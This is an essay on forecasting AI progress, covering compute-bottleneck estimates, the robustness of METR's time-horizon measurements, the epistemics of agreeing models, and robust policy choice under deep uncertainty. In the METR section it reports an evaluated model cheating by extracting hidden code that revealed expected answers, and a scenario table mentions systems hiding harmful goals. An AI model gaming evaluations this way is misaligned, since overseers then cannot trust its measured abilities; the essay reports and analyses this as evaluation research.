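The forecasters and titotal disagreed about a curve that nobody can observe yet. A structural assumption can also reverse the answer drawn from a single set of past data, as it does in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The paper examines whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion while the number of chips stays fixed, or whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop them.

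The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that wants the same amount of research will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L into a quantity of research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

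The number γ sets the relative importance of compute. The formula breaks down at σ = 1, where K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of the simple model at the start of this section, takes its place. If the two inputs matter equally and compute is fixed, extra labour has these effects:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
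| 0.5 | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more labour always helps. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has an upper limit.

In the model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is their present quality. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. When AI does the research, better algorithms supply more labour. If σ is above 1, an explosion follows when φ + λ exceeds 1, but if σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

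They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee. The baseline specification treats this as firms substituting compute for labour, and gives a σ of 2.58. The other specification assumes that researchers need to experiment on models nearly as large as the best ones. Such experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

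Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the measurements:

| Version | Baseline | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model's form matters more than the other choices, since even the lowest figure in the first column is well above the highest in the second. In the first column, a different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude values slightly above 1. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true only of the second column. The case for an explosion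 therefore depends on how one measures compute prices as well as on which specification is right.

The second column has a serious weakness too. The firms don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every firm in every year. Once the regression controls for training compute, relative prices can then explain only the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

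Later economic models have not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experimental compute to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them, along with possible shortages of human labour, training compute and data.

More recently, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. That counts against the view that extra labour is useless without extra compute. But a twofold speed-up is about the maximum in the last row of the table of research effort, so it doesn't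 show that labour and compute are substitutes. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

### How METR's modelling choices change its measurements

METR also produces the time horizons that *AI 2027* extrapolated. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and fits a curve that predicts their success rate from how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

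In March 2026, METR (2026) tested how much these measurements depend on modelling choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had flattened recent models' curves and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction cut some of those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other changes, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
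|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

Oddly, the horizon in the second row falls when the model does *better*. Under METR's curve, a capable model should almost never fail a very easy task. If it fails a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter everywhere, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for this model that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2.

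The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The March study estimated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

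Most of these results fall within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. However, the study mostly changed one thing at a time. A full multiverse analysis would also combine the private tasks with each alternative curve and each correction for noise. Some of the reductions probably overlap, so multiplying them together would be a poor substitute for running the combinations.

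A scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
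| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considered none of the three robust, and it says that this set of tasks does not give reliable values above 16 hours. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in ability. This conclusion did not depend on the horizon, so METR could reach it without deciding how to score cheating.

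### From 12 hours to a working month

Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour working month would take AI about 3.8 doublings. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At those rates, AI would reach the one-month horizon in about 11 months or 24 months, respectively.

We can turn this calculation into a multiverse analysis by also trying the 7.2-hour starting horizon from private tasks and the accelerating growth curve from *AI 2027*.

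| Start | First doubling | Steady doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89 days | 11 months | 10 months |
| 12 hours | 196 days | 24 months | 21 months |
| 7.2 hours | 89 days | 13 months | 11 months |
| 7.2 hours | 196 days | 29 months | 24 months |

The eight answers run from 10 to 29 months. Changing the doubling time adds between 12 and 16 months, whereas changing the start or the shape of the curve never changes the answer by more than five. Acceleration has little time to build up over so few doublings. For a ten-year horizon, starting from 12 hours, the shape changes the answer by 11 months with the faster doubling time and 25 with the slower one. The shape of the curve is therefore worth debating for distant milestones, but for the next few doublings it is more useful to find out how fast horizons are growing.

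METR's two doubling times predate its March correction, which reduced the horizons of recent models more than those of most earlier ones. The correction should therefore have lengthened the recent doubling time, but probably only slightly. If it took the full 20% off the horizons of the latest models and nothing off those of models from two years before, the recent doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

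Newer figures give different rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, the increase from 12 hours would take about 15 months. Growth may also be speeding up, although the evidence depends on which models one includes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. That reading no longer works when one adds the company's unreleased models, which also raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

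Doubling times seem less sensitive to measurement choices than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks.

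Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) fits a flexible curve to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, where METR uses a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. On the flexible curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in horizons may therefore have been easier than future growth will be.

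### Weighing good and bad specifications

Critics of multiverse analysis object that it gives poor specifications the same weight as good ones. In titotal's table, three of the six curves reach a 1.5-month horizon before 2028. An analyst could raise that to six out of nine by adding three more variants of the accelerating curve, without learning anything about AI, so the share of specifications that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true.

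Defenders can reply that the analyst should include only choices with a good reason behind them, preferably picked before seeing the results, and should use the spread in the results to find out which choices matter. The method does not require giving every version of the model equal weight. METR compared its alternative curves by removing a family of similar tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted results on the removed tasks. A version that gave every AI model the same slope predicted them best. Fithian likewise defends his flexible curve on the grounds that it better predicts data withheld from the fit.

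Whitfill and Wu's two specifications are harder to rank. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. There are good grounds for doubting both specifications, and averaging their estimates would give a number that neither supports.

Past data also gives little basis for ranking curves that separate only in the future. METR rejected straight-line and hyperbolic growth because an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It rejected a levelling-off curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity makes such a curve hard to fit, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that matched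 the past almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Weighting cannot make up for a specification that nobody included. ErnestScribbler's variations change how METR's human times enter the analysis, but all of them use METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tasks are much tidier than real research, and that the length of real work OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR has started to add less tidy tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), AI models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The steady doubling time describes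 tasks that a computer can mark. To forecast when AI could do a month of research, a forecaster has to add an assumption about how far that progress carries over to research, and vary that assumption too.

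## When agreement between models counts as evidence

If many versions of a model give the same answer, that answer may have more support than any one version could give it, depending on why they agree. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much such agreement can prove.

### Truth from false models

Levins (1966) noted in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, and every simplified model is false somewhere. To tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications, Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the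 intersection of independent lies", and he called a result a *robust theorem* if all the models led to similar results.

His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can cope with a wide range of conditions. One of his models allowed only a few distinct habitats. Another allowed a continuous range of conditions but assumed that being fit for one condition didn't help in any other. Both ignored genetics, so he built a third model around a single gene with two variants. All three supported the claim.

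He also described a theorem that failed, which is perhaps more instructive. A standard equation for population growth is:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. The equation implies that a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Another biologist, Leigh, had derived the same result from a model of many predators and prey that contained no K. But Levins found that both models gave this result because a high r also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended r to mean that, and it may not be true of real species. Adding outside predators that remove a constant fraction p of the population can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so if K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with an r of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with an r of 0.5 settles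 at 800.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models. He thought scientists distinguish real things from illusions by checking whether several independent methods detect them, whether those methods are instruments, experiments or mathematical derivations. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* repeats Wimsatt's calculation. If each of *n* methods has the same chance *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. Three such methods that each mislead us a third of the time would all mislead us together only one time in 27.

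### What the shared core supports

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins treated agreement between models as evidence without any observation of the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if we know that they are all false, or have no idea whether any is true, what they all imply may be false. Modellers usually look for robust results because they know their models are false, so they usually can't rely on that guarantee. Orzack and Sober also denied that the models were independent. Levins's method requires them to share an assumption, and if that assumption is false, they may all give the same wrong result.

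Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most models are partly true and partly false. Each one combines a core C, which the modellers trust or want to test, with a variable part V, which they add for convenience or because it might hold in some cases. If C implies the result R when combined with each of V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, then C implies R as long as at least one of the V's holds. If the V's cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. They rarely do, but a wider range of V's justifies more confidence. Modellers use observation to choose the core and the plausible variations, and again to test the predictions.

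This is a good answer to the charge of ignoring evidence, but it also limits what agreement can show. The models support the claim "if C, then R" but give no reason to believe C. If C is 60% likely and guarantees R, then R is at least 60% likely, and another hundred models built on C would not change that figure.

Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) turned Levins's idea into a procedure. The analyst compares a varied group of models to find a common result, then looks for the common structure that produces it. This leads to the claim that, other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow. The analyst must then interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things and find out which conditions would stop the structure from producing the result.

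Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle, which holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey will increase the number of prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is *r*/*a* and the average number of prey is *m*/(*ab*), where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* is the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* is the rate at which they turn caught prey into young. The poison lowers *r* and raises *m*. In the table, which uses invented values, *a* is 0.01, *b* is 0.1, *r* falls from 1 to 0.8, and *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

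| Model | Prey before and after | Predators before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but predators limits the prey | 500, 700 | 100, 80 |
| The environment can support only 2,000 prey | 500, 700 | 75, 52 |

The principle also holds in a model where predators stop hunting when they are full. The simplest model predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but this no longer follows once the modeller limits the prey's numbers. Comparing the models therefore shows which of the simplest model's predictions to take seriously.

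Weisberg thinks the procedure picks out the principle as worth believing but does not confirm it. Confidence in the principle comes from the past success of such equations in describing real populations, and that support may not carry over to a new subject. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen (2012) argue that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models, using as their case study the application of predator–prey equations to the spread of technologies. Models of when AI will automate AI research have even less past success to draw on, because that automation hasn't happened yet.

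### Three models and a 10% prior

A reader might give some claim about future AI a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, before learning that three models support it. Each model is three times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. If the models' errors are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by three for each model and gets 27 to 9, or 75%. If two of the models only repeat the other one, the reader should multiply once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. The result depends on how the models are connected as well as on the figure for each one, as it does with overlapping routes to a catastrophe.

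Most sets of models share some sources of error but not others. Suppose every model supports the claim if it is true, and each has a one-in-three chance of supporting it if it is false. Part of that chance comes from a shared assumption that makes all the models wrong at once, and the rest comes from separate errors.

| Chance of a shared error if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after three models agree | Limit as more models agree |
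|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 10% | 49% | 53% |
| 20% | 35% | 36% |
| 33% | 25% | 25% |

A one-in-ten chance of a shared error lowers the reader's confidence in the conclusion from 75% to 50%. It also limits how far more models can raise that confidence, since a thousand more with the same assumption would add only four percentage points. Anyone with time to build a fourth model would usually do better to check the shared assumption.

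### Climate models and bathroom scales

Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) looked through six leading journals and found 118 climate science articles since 1990 that drew confidence from agreement between models. They pointed out that the significance of such agreement depends on how independent the models are, and that modellers had not evaluated this.

*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker 2011) asks whether agreement between models shows that a prediction about the future climate is likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes the existing evidence for it more secure. Parker concluded that, for the climate models of the time, none of the arguments she examined established any of these. Her conclusion doesn't affect any support a prediction gets from physics or past measurements. Dethier calls Parker's view the apparent consensus among those who write about climate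 models. Lloyd had defended agreement as a strength of these models, partly because many different ones gave greenhouse gases a central causal role, but she acknowledges that philosophers of science usually don't count robustness as a sign of accuracy.

In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) offers an explanation of why agreement between models seems more impressive than it should. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs that much, because separate faults would be very unlikely to produce the same number. The person's weight explains the readings by causing them. Models don't measure their subject in this way. The climate of 2100 cannot cause today's models to agree about it, so the truth of their prediction doesn't explain the agreement unless there is some further reason to expect these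 models to be right. Harris allows that there is sometimes such a reason, but it has to be argued for separately.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks that independence is the wrong thing to look for, and he illustrates this with Robert Brown's experiments. In 1827 Brown, a botanist, saw pollen grains jostling in water. To test whether the unusual size and shape of that plant's pollen caused the motion, he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. To test whether the cause was a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. These experiments shared most of their equipment and methods, so a fault in one would have cast doubt on the others. They were still persuasive because each one changed the feature that a rival explanation depended on. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the movement of molecules in the liquid.

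On Schupbach's account, a new model's agreement adds support for a claim when we would expect the model to agree if the claim were true and to disagree if a rival explanation of the earlier agreement were correct. The new model may otherwise be nearly identical to an earlier one.

In another example with invented numbers, several models agree on a claim. A reader gives a 25% chance that the claim is true, a 60% chance that it is false and the models agree because they share an assumption, and a 15% chance that it is false and they agree for some other reason. A new model that drops the assumption would agree with the others 90% of the time in the first case, 10% in the second and 50% in the third. A new model that keeps the assumption would have the same rates except in the second case, where it would agree 90% of the time.

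| New model | Probability of the claim if the model agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shared assumption | 27% | 16% |
| Drops the shared assumption | 63% | 4% |

The method deals only with rival explanations that somebody has thought of. The experiments on fault trees suggest that people will give too little weight to the rest, so the 15% in this example may well be too low.

It also helps to know what kind of assumption the new model drops. Harris describes Kuorikoski and colleagues' distinction between assumptions that leave out a real influence and assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. Ignoring the prey's limited food supply leaves out a real influence, while a straight-line formula for how many prey a predator catches only simplifies the mathematics. If a result disappears when the modeller puts a real influence back, that influence matters, but if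 it disappears when the modeller changes a convenient formula, the result was probably an artefact. In a forecast about AI, ignoring a possible electricity shortage leaves out a real influence, while the exact shape of a growth curve is often just a mathematical convenience.

### Three anchors for one AI forecast

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* model set off the dispute about accelerating curves, now forecasts when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

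The original version of this model used METR's time horizons as its *anchor*, the measurement that ties the forecast to data. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reply apparently from one of the forecasters suggested two other possible anchors. One was *uplift*, how much AI speeds up people's coding, which the writer thought would be significantly better than METR's trend if somebody had solid data on it. The other was revenue, for example if income from AI coding looked likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. The team's next update turned to both. The AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier and that better modelling and evidence had made the team somewhat more confident.

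The three anchors can each mislead in a different way.

| Anchor | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | The length of software task AI can complete | The test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Coding speed-up | How much faster people write software with AI | Helping an engineer may be far easier than replacing one |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI coding | Prices depend on competition and discounts as well as ability |

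These differences are useful because, if engineers work much faster with each new generation of AI, it is harder to dismiss METR's trend as an artefact of tidy tasks. The anchors also resemble Harris's scales, because the present ability of AI systems causes long time horizons, faster engineering and higher sales. If all three are rising quickly, that is good evidence that AI is getting better at coding now.

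But the ability of AI in 2028 doesn't cause any of today's measurements. To turn an anchor into a date, the forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and that a particular level of it corresponds to an Automated Coder. Continued growth usually requires investment and computing power to keep growing too. The past data also overlap, because a single impressive model can lengthen the horizon, speed up engineers and attract customers at once.

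In the project's original model, the time-horizon anchor sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Suppose the other two anchors work the same way, and the three requirements are 1,000, 300 and 3,000 times today's level. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the dates are about 3, 2.5 and 3.5 years away. This agreement looks reassuring. But if investors lose patience and tenfold growth takes two years, the dates are about 6, 5 and 7 years away. The anchors still agree fairly well, even though the original forecast was about three years too early.

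A truly different method would not depend on these trends continuing. A forecaster could collect past technologies that had grown steadily for several years, and count how many kept up the pace for as many further doublings as the forecast requires. An economist could estimate how much electricity, money and chip-making capacity will be available, and check whether that would support the projected growth. A company could try running a software project for several months without human engineers, which would test the threshold instead of extrapolating towards it. An estimate based on the computing power of the human brain would be only partly different, because it replaces the threshold but still needs a projection of how fast computing power will grow.

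### A survey that gives later dates

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave much later dates. The earlier of its two medians, for machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI company could stop needing software engineers long before machines could do every job, so the survey doesn't flatly contradict a median of 2028 for an Automated Coder.

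A survey is still a useful comparison, because its respondents don't have to extend a curve and can consider obstacles that none of the anchors measures. It has its own weaknesses, including the wide gap between those two medians. Its respondents also read many of the same papers and follow the same news, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

To compare the two methods, one would ask such researchers directly whether an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that most would say no if the claim is false, and a 50% chance even if it is true, since their dates have been moving earlier and may still be too late. A majority answering no would then divide the odds of the claim by 1.6. Someone who had reached 75% by treating the three anchors as independent would drop to 65%, and someone who had reached 25%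 by treating them as repeating one another would drop to 17%. Both estimates change a little, but the two people disagree mainly about how many separate pieces of evidence the anchors provide.

### Asking whether the conclusion was ever at risk

When several methods agree, a reader can name the assumption they all share and ask whether dropping it could change the conclusion. The answer may differ for two conclusions drawn from the same methods. A good uplift study could undermine the claim that AI is rapidly getting better at coding, because it could find that engineers work no faster with AI. But if each anchor assumes that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate, no comparison between the anchors could undermine the claim that an Automated Coder will arrive by 2028.

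Agreement from a model that drops the assumption is weaker evidence if the modeller would not have accepted a different answer. A modeller who gets 2029 may publish it, while one who gets 2060 may look for a mistake in the code. In the earlier example, agreement from a model without the shared assumption raised the probability of the claim from 25% to 63%. If the modeller would have reworked half of all disagreeing versions until they agreed, the same published result should raise it only to 35%. Modellers can avoid most of this weakening by writing down beforehand which result would count against the conclusion, and by publishing the result either way.

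## Choosing actions that hold up across many scenarios

Governments and companies can look for an action that would turn out acceptably in every future they can't rule out, rather than asking which future is likely. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents a method of policy analysis based on this approach. The method is for *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Disputes about future AI usually involve all three problems.

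### Measuring an action by its regret

Suppose a government has three ways to spend its AI budget. Action A puts all the money into helping businesses adopt existing systems, action C puts it all into preparing for far more powerful ones, and action B splits it between the two. The table gives an invented payoff for each action in each scenario, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse an action does in a scenario than the best action for that scenario.

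| Action | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| B | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| C | 0 (10) | 3 (3) | 9 (0) | 10 |

B is the best choice only if progress is medium, but its worst regret is 4, against 9 for A and 10 for C. Around 1950, the statistician L. J. Savage described the rule of choosing the action with the smallest worst regret. Lempert and colleagues use a looser version, in which a robust strategy has small regret over a wide range of futures and by several different measures of success. They also suggest dividing regret by the best payoff available in each future, because a $100 shortfall matters more when the best choice earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. B also does best on this measure, with a worst relative regret of 44%, against 100% for both A and C.

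Nobody needed a probability to work out these regrets, but probabilities can still change the decision. Let *p* be the probability of slow progress, and suppose that medium and fast progress are equally likely. The expected values of A and B are:

A: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*)/2 + 0 = 1 + 9*p*

B: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*)/2 + 5(1 − *p*)/2 = 5.5 + 1.5*p*

A and B have the same expected value when *p* is 60%, and above that A's is higher. C has a higher expected value than B only when *p* is below about 7%. An official who puts the probability of slow progress at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 50% can therefore both choose B without settling their disagreement, while someone who is 80% sure of slow progress has good reason to prefer A. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of check whenever an analysis uses probabilities.

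### How robust decision making works

*Robust decision making*, the method Lempert and colleagues propose, uses a computer to make such comparisons across hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analyst first lists the possible actions, the uncertain facts that could affect them, and the measures that different people would use to judge the results. A simulation model connects these. The computer tests each action in a wide range of futures. The analyst then finds the futures in which an action has high regret, works out what they have in common, revises the action to fix the weakness, and tests it again. After several rounds, the decision-makers see which trade-offs remain.

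To test a claim that a strategy does well in every plausible future, the analyst uses a computer to search for one where it fails. The claim becomes more credible if a thorough search finds none.

A revised action is often *adaptive*, meaning it includes a rule for changing course as new information arrives. In the budget example, B does worst if progress is fast. The government could start with B but agree to move the remaining money into preparation if a warning sign appears, such as AI systems taking over most of a laboratory's research. Suppose the payoffs for this version are 7 if progress is slow, 5 if it is medium (because of false alarms) and 7 if it is fast. Its worst regret is then 3, compared with 4 for B. But if the sign appears too late to be useful, the payoff under fast progress drops back to 5 and the worst regret returns to 4. The analyst would next need to find out how early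 such a sign is likely to appear.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. They found that no fixed strategy was robust. The most promising adaptive strategy set ten-year milestones for environmental performance and adjusted policy every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. It did well over a wide range of futures by four measures of success. The team then tested it against surprises invented by RAND colleagues, who stood in for the interested parties. It still did badly in a few futures, and the analysis ended by describing the bet a government would make by ignoring them. Lempert and colleagues did not offer the analysis as advice on environmental policy.

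The method needs a simulation that can produce a wide variety of plausible futures. People planning for AI have mostly worked with a handful of written scenarios and their own judgement instead.

### Two sets of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five futures that British officials can use to test their policies. It replaces an earlier set, for which the office consulted more than 70 experts in 2023. The earlier set started from five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

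The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Organisations limit what AI may do, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Many companies compete, models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
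| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and some systems hide goals that could cause severe harm |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. An official who compared only slow and fast progress would miss this difference and might assume that slow progress makes AI safe. The Government Office for Science expects capabilities and adoption to keep increasing, though adoption will be uneven. It warns that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements.

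The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that officials can add their own and assess how it would perform. They also don't include probabilities, so officials can use them to compare policies by regret but would have to supply their own probabilities to calculate expected value.

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five futures and recommends actions. In Plateau, progress slows; in Big AI, a few companies dominate; in Arms Race, the United States and China compete; in Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk; and in Takeoff, AI automates its own development. Evaluators judged more than forty policies by their urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the five futures. The twenty they kept include paying AI experts in government nearly as much as companies do, using AI to defend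 critical infrastructure from hackers, and funding basic research on AI safety.

They used their own judgement instead of a simulation, so the result depends on how well they imagined each policy in each future. CFG also describes the twenty policies as a system in which missing parts undermine the whole, which makes the plan conjunctive. If each policy had an independent 90% chance of adoption, the chance that Europe would adopt all twenty would be only 12%. It would be somewhat higher if the policies tended to be adopted or rejected together. CFG itself rates one of the most urgent policies, a unified European capital market, as having low political prospects and high difficulty. The futures differ in what happens to AI, so they don't test what happens if Europe carries out only half of the plan.

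### What two opposing camps agree to do

Some of the best evidence that people can agree on actions without agreeing on a forecast comes from the *AI 2027* forecasters and two of their most prominent critics, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Averaging the forecasts would not help a government much, since it would produce a plan for a world that neither side expects.

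In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen were the co-authors from the *AI 2027* side. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. According to Asterisk, the project grew out of a two-day workshop where some of the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

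They disagree greatly about the longer term. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The table lists the main policies that all five authors supported, each beside a disagreement that does not undermine support for it.

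| Agreed policy | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research, but build other controls that work even if alignment fails | Whether those other controls could restrain AI much more capable than people |
| Do not let current AI control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | Whether AI will become reliable at everyday tasks within about ten years or take much longer |
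| Make leading developers disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test their systems, and protect whistleblowers | When strong AGI will arrive |
| Build expertise inside government | How suddenly AI will change the economy |
| Let useful AI products spread through the economy | Whether AI will be one more general-purpose technology or more important than any before it |
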